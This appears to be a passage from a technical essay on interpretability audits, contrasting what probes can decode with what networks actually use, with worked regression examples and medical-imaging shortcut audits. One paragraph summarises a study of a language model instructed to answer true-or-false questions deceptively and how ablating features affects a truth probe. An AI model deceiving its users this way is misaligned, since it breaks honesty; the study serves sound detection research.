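Probes predicted phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. But when the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few for a firm conclusion.

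The removal method can delete too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that the original method deleted hundreds of directions. For two of the properties, deleting the same number of random directions did even more damage. They also tried two more precise methods, which delete only one direction per class. With one of these, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 86.9 per cent, while random removal had almost no effect. BERT therefore does seem to use part of speech, but less than it appeared to in the original experiment. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but deleting too much makes a property look more important than it is, so this flaw can't explain why removing phrase boundaries did no harm.

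Later experiments found similar gaps in other kinds of network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects and then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying could switch the answer to the other image's count.

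Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap between the first two groups was much smaller (12 per cent against 8.5) when they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, so the features that mattered mainly to the probe also had some effect on the model's answers.

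*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all carry information about age, race and sex in their second-to-last layer. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, compared chest X-ray networks that encoded age about equally well, as measured by training a new output layer, which could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance gap was 1.6 per cent per decade of age for networks trained on data where age and disease were unrelated, and 47 per cent for networks trained on data with a strong link between the two. How well a network encoded age was therefore a poor guide to how unfairly it treated patients of different ages.

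### The outcome as a regressor

The regression may also give a high score to a concept that has no connection with the layer, because of another variable in the regression. The outcome column, which Rane and colleagues recommend including, can have this effect.

Suppose a unit responds only to how alarming a mole looks (s), so that h = s. The outcome is a risk score, y = s + c, where c is the patient's family history of skin cancer. Family history doesn't show in the photograph, and s and c are independent with equal variance. An auditor has labels for c and y but not for s. Since s = y − c, the two labels together explain the unit perfectly:

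| Measure | Family history (c) | Outcome (y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drop in R² | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| LMG share | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| ICON | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Marginal R² correctly gives family history a score of zero, and so does Pratt's measure, because it multiplies the coefficient by a correlation of zero. The other measures give family history credit because, among patients with the same risk score, a worse family history implies a less alarming mole. Holding the outcome fixed thus creates a negative association between two independent variables. Statisticians call a variable that two others influence, such as y, a *collider*. ICON enters the outcome first because the outcome has the higher marginal R², but family history still adds 0.5 when it enters second.

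This is an extreme case, since real outcomes also depend on many other things. If the outcome correlates at a with the unit and at b with a concept that is unrelated to the unit, the concept's drop in R² is

a²b² / (1 − b²)

With both correlations at 0.3, the drop is only 0.009. The binge-drinking network is 60 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between its answers and the outcome. A concept that correlated with drinking at 0.2 would therefore gain only about 0.002 at the output. The problem shouldn't arise in the brain-age audit, because none of the concepts can influence a person's age. The problem is most serious when the network predicts the outcome well and the list includes strong causes of the outcome that the image doesn't show. The ToyBrains benchmark hardly tested for this, because only three of the 100 concepts in its pool were of this kind.

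Leaving out the outcome can also mislead when the unit responds to a real sign of disease that nobody has labelled. Suppose one of the concepts is a drug that patients start taking after the diagnosis, and the correlations are the same as in the bystander case, with the diagnosis as A and the drug as B. Without the outcome column, the drug scores 0.23 on every measure, so the network appears to use it as a shortcut. Adding the column makes the drug's coefficient and its drop both zero, because the outcome stands in for the unlabelled sign.

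An auditor can easily fit the model with and without the outcome. If a concept's score is high only without the outcome, the concept is probably a correlate of the outcome. If its score is high only with the outcome, the auditor should suspect a collider, particularly if the concept is a known cause of the outcome and is not visible in the image. A suppressor, such as B in the opposing case, can produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not prove that there is a collider.

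### Noisy labels

As noted earlier, a bystander regains some credit if the label for the real driver is inaccurate. Labels from questionnaires often are. Statisticians describe the accuracy of a label by its *reliability*, the share of its variance that reflects the true value. In the bystander case, suppose the label for A has a reliability of 0.7. It then correlates with the true A at √0.7, or 0.84, and all its other correlations shrink by the same factor. Its correlation with the unit falls from 0.8 to 0.67 and its correlation with B from 0.6 to 0.50, while B still correlates with the unit at 0.48. B's coefficient becomes

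(0.48 − 0.50 × 0.67) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.19

| Measure | A, exact label | B | A, reliability 0.7 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 0.64 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Drop in R² | 0.41 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| LMG share | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

B's drop of 0.03 is much smaller than A's, but sampling error doesn't explain it. With 500 examples, the standard error of B's coefficient is about 0.04, so the coefficient is five standard errors from zero. A significance test would therefore support the mistaken conclusion that B matters, and a larger dataset would make that conclusion look more certain.

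If the auditor knows the reliability, dividing the label's correlations by its square root, √0.7, restores them to 0.8 and 0.6 and returns B's coefficient to zero. To estimate the reliability, two people can label the same examples independently. The correlation between their labels equals the reliability if both are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss faint rulers, the estimate will be too high and the correction too small.

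### Missing and nonlinear concepts

A missing concept is the extreme case of a noisy one. Rane and colleagues suggest that an auditor can treat a large unexplained share as a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete. This works poorly when the missing concept is strongly correlated with a listed one, which is also when the risk of a misleading score is greatest. If B in the bystander case correlated with A at 0.95, leaving A out would raise the unexplained share only from 36 to 42 per cent. In a hidden layer where 80 per cent is already unexplained, an auditor would not notice a change of that size.

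Concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly can cause a similar error even when they are on the list. Suppose a unit measures the squared distance of a patient's age from the average, and ages follow a normal distribution. Age then has no linear association with the unit. Suppose the list also includes a yes-or-no label that marks the middle half of the age range, as "in mid-career" might. All four measures give age a score of zero and the label a score of 0.37, because the label doesn't correlate with age. The measures can therefore agree on a ranking that is wrong. Adding a column for squared age, centred on the average, would fix this example, because the regression could then explain the unit completely and the label's coefficient would fall to zero. For a continuous concept such as age, it's probably worth adding a squared term and treating the two columns as a block.

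### The skin-cancer audit

The medical audits by Rane and colleagues test how far such scores agree with what networks learned. They compared ICON with linear probes and, for the skin photographs, with concept activation vectors. They did not run the four standard measures on these networks, so the audits provide little direct evidence about marginal R², squared coefficients, the drop in R² or LMG.

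To create a shortcut in the skin cancer data, the researchers pasted an artificial microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma photographs, from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of ten, and trained one network on each version. They then measured how much each network relied on the lens by comparing its accuracy on photographs with and without lenses. The difference rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with 10 per cent lenses to 7.0 points at 90 per cent. ICON's score for the lens at the output also rose, from about 0 to 43 per cent of the total importance it assigned to the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. The score therefore rose with the networks' reliance on the lens, but it does not measure the share of accuracy that came from the lens.

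Another audit used the network trained without lenses and sets of photographs in which the lens correlated with melanoma at between 0.30 and 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers for every set. The probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent. A further test used an artificial timestamp, which was absent from every network's training data, on a network that relied slightly on the lens. The timestamp correlated with the lens at up to 0.95. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1 per cent, while one version of the concept activation vectors gave it about 9 per cent and the other varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent.

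The drop in R² would probably have handled the lens about as well as ICON did. The researchers inserted the lens into melanoma photographs at random, so if the output does not depend on it, its true coefficient is zero once the regression includes the diagnosis. With 2,459 photographs, chance would add at most about 0.0004 to the lens's drop in R². Marginal R² would have failed badly, because the lens's correlation of 0.94 with melanoma would give it 88 per cent of melanoma's score.

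Rane and colleagues also assumed that the lens's true importance in the last two layers was zero, because the network had never trained on it. But a large dark ring around a mole could still affect a network that had never trained on one, just as a change of tense might affect a network trained only on the past tense. The low ICON scores suggest that the ring didn't affect this network, at least not linearly. Running the same photographs with and without the lens and comparing the outputs would test this directly.

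### The binge-drinking audit

In the binge-drinking network, ICON's score for sex grew from layer to layer and was the highest of any concept at the output. The outcome explained almost no additional variance once sex was in the regression. The probe ranked sex highly too, but it also assigned importance to the outcome and several health variables, including body-mass index.

To check the result, the researchers trained a second network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent, so two-thirds of the advantage over chance disappeared. The size of the original correlation supports the same reading. With about equal numbers of men and women, and of drinkers and non-drinkers, a correlation of 0.23 means that someone who knew only a person's sex could predict binge drinking correctly 61.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than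 the original network.

The remaining 3.3 points could be a weak trace of drinking, another shortcut, or luck. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is 1.4 points, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. The check also can't separate sex from traits correlated with it. For example, the first network may have responded to brain size, and balancing the sample by sex largely removes any link between drinking and brain size that comes from sex.

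### The brain-age audit

The network that predicts age from brain scans had an average error of 2.9 years. ICON assigned 77 per cent of the variance in its output to age and under 1 per cent to the other concepts combined. The probe gave high scores to many concepts. The researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two further tests on each.

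The *out-of-distribution test* compares the network's error on two groups of people with the same age distribution. In the first group, the concept has its natural correlation with age. The researchers chose participants for the second group so that the concept and age are uncorrelated. If the network uses employment status to help predict age, for example, its error should be higher in the second group.

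The *conditional independence test* predicts both the network's output and the concept being tested from age and the other seven concepts, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If they are, the concept carries information about the output that the other variables don't.

| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Independence test, χ² | Largest p-value |
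|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not possible | 89.3 | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | 19.2 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol frequency | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | 29.0 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 10.9 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 8.1 | 0.011 |
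| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not possible | 6.4 | 0.15 |

The scores are averages over five networks, and the p-value is the largest of the five. None of the changes in error was significant. The researchers could not build the second group for scan date and employment status because the data lacked some combinations, such as retired people in the youngest age band.

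The independence test found a significant link for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. Rane and colleagues take this as a sign that even ICON's very small scores reflect real dependencies. The match is less impressive than it looks because blood pressure narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a threshold of 0.0063 after correction for eight tests. Counting blood pressure as significant would have broken the match, since ICON ranked it below the table position, which showed no sign of a link.

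The test also resembles the measures that condition on other variables. If the two predictions came from linear regressions instead of the researchers' random forests, the test would amount to checking whether the concept's coefficient is zero in a regression on these eight concepts and age. It was therefore likely to agree with ICON rather than with the probe, and an auditor using the drop in R² would probably have reached a similar list. The test also shares the weaknesses of those measures. For example, alcohol frequency is self-reported, and its link with the output could come from an unlabelled aspect of health.

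The out-of-distribution test depends less on the regression, because it measures the network's performance directly. But it can detect the use of a concept only if that concept correlates with age. If men and women in the sample have similar ages, removing the correlation between sex and age changes almost nothing, so the error would stay the same even if the network used the concept of sex.

### Tests that can establish use

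The most direct test is to change the concept in the input and leave everything else alone. For example, running the same photograph through the network with and without a ruler shows whether each layer's activations and the final prediction depend on the ruler. Correlations between concepts in the dataset can't affect the result. Comparing outputs for each photograph is also more sensitive than comparing accuracy, which changes only when a diagnosis does. The edited images must look realistic, because a network may react to the edges of a badly pasted ruler. The test also can't be used for concepts that nobody can edit in the input, such as a person's income or sex in a brain scan.

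For such concepts, an auditor can test the network on examples in which the concept no longer correlates with the outcome. Glocker and colleagues did this for race by resampling their X-ray test sets to balance race, age and the frequency of disease. The differences in error rates between groups partly disappeared, so some of the original gap came from the make-up of the test set rather than from the model. Resampling works only when the data contain enough examples of the unusual combinations, and the brain-age audit had too few for two of its eight concepts.

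Retraining on balanced data, as in the binge-drinking audit, shows how well a network can do when the shortcut no longer helps. If accuracy drops sharply, the training data probably contained little else to learn. However, the result is about a new network, not the one under audit. Even if accuracy stays high, the original network may have relied on the shortcut, because the shortcut did help on the data it was trained on.

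Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, each with a second output that predicted age. They varied whether training encouraged or discouraged the encoding of age, to test whether networks that encoded it better also treated age groups less equally. On data with a strong link between age and disease, the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness was −0.67, meaning that better encoding went with more unfairness. On balanced data it was 0.12, which was not significant. A skin model also encoded age strongly, and its accuracy in detecting acne varied greatly with age, but changing the encoding made no clear difference to its unfairness, which seems to have had some other cause. Retraining needs far more computation than a regression, and it tests a way of training networks rather than one finished network.

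The remaining option is to change the activations, which works on a trained network and doesn't require editing images. An experimenter can delete a concept's direction from a layer, as Elazar and colleagues did, or copy activations between examples, as Huang and Chang did, and see whether the output changes. Unlike a regression score, this directly tests whether later layers use what was removed or replaced.

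Deletion can also make a bystander look like a concept the network uses. In the bystander case, the layer has a single unit that depends only on A but correlates with B at 0.48. Deleting all linear information about B requires deleting the unit, which also deletes A. The output would change a great deal, and the experimenter might conclude that the network uses B. To control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues give the true labels for the deleted property back to the network and retrain only the layers after the deletion. If the network relied on B alone, the labels should restore its performance. Here they would recover only 23 per cent of the unit's variance, which shows that the deletion removed something besides B.
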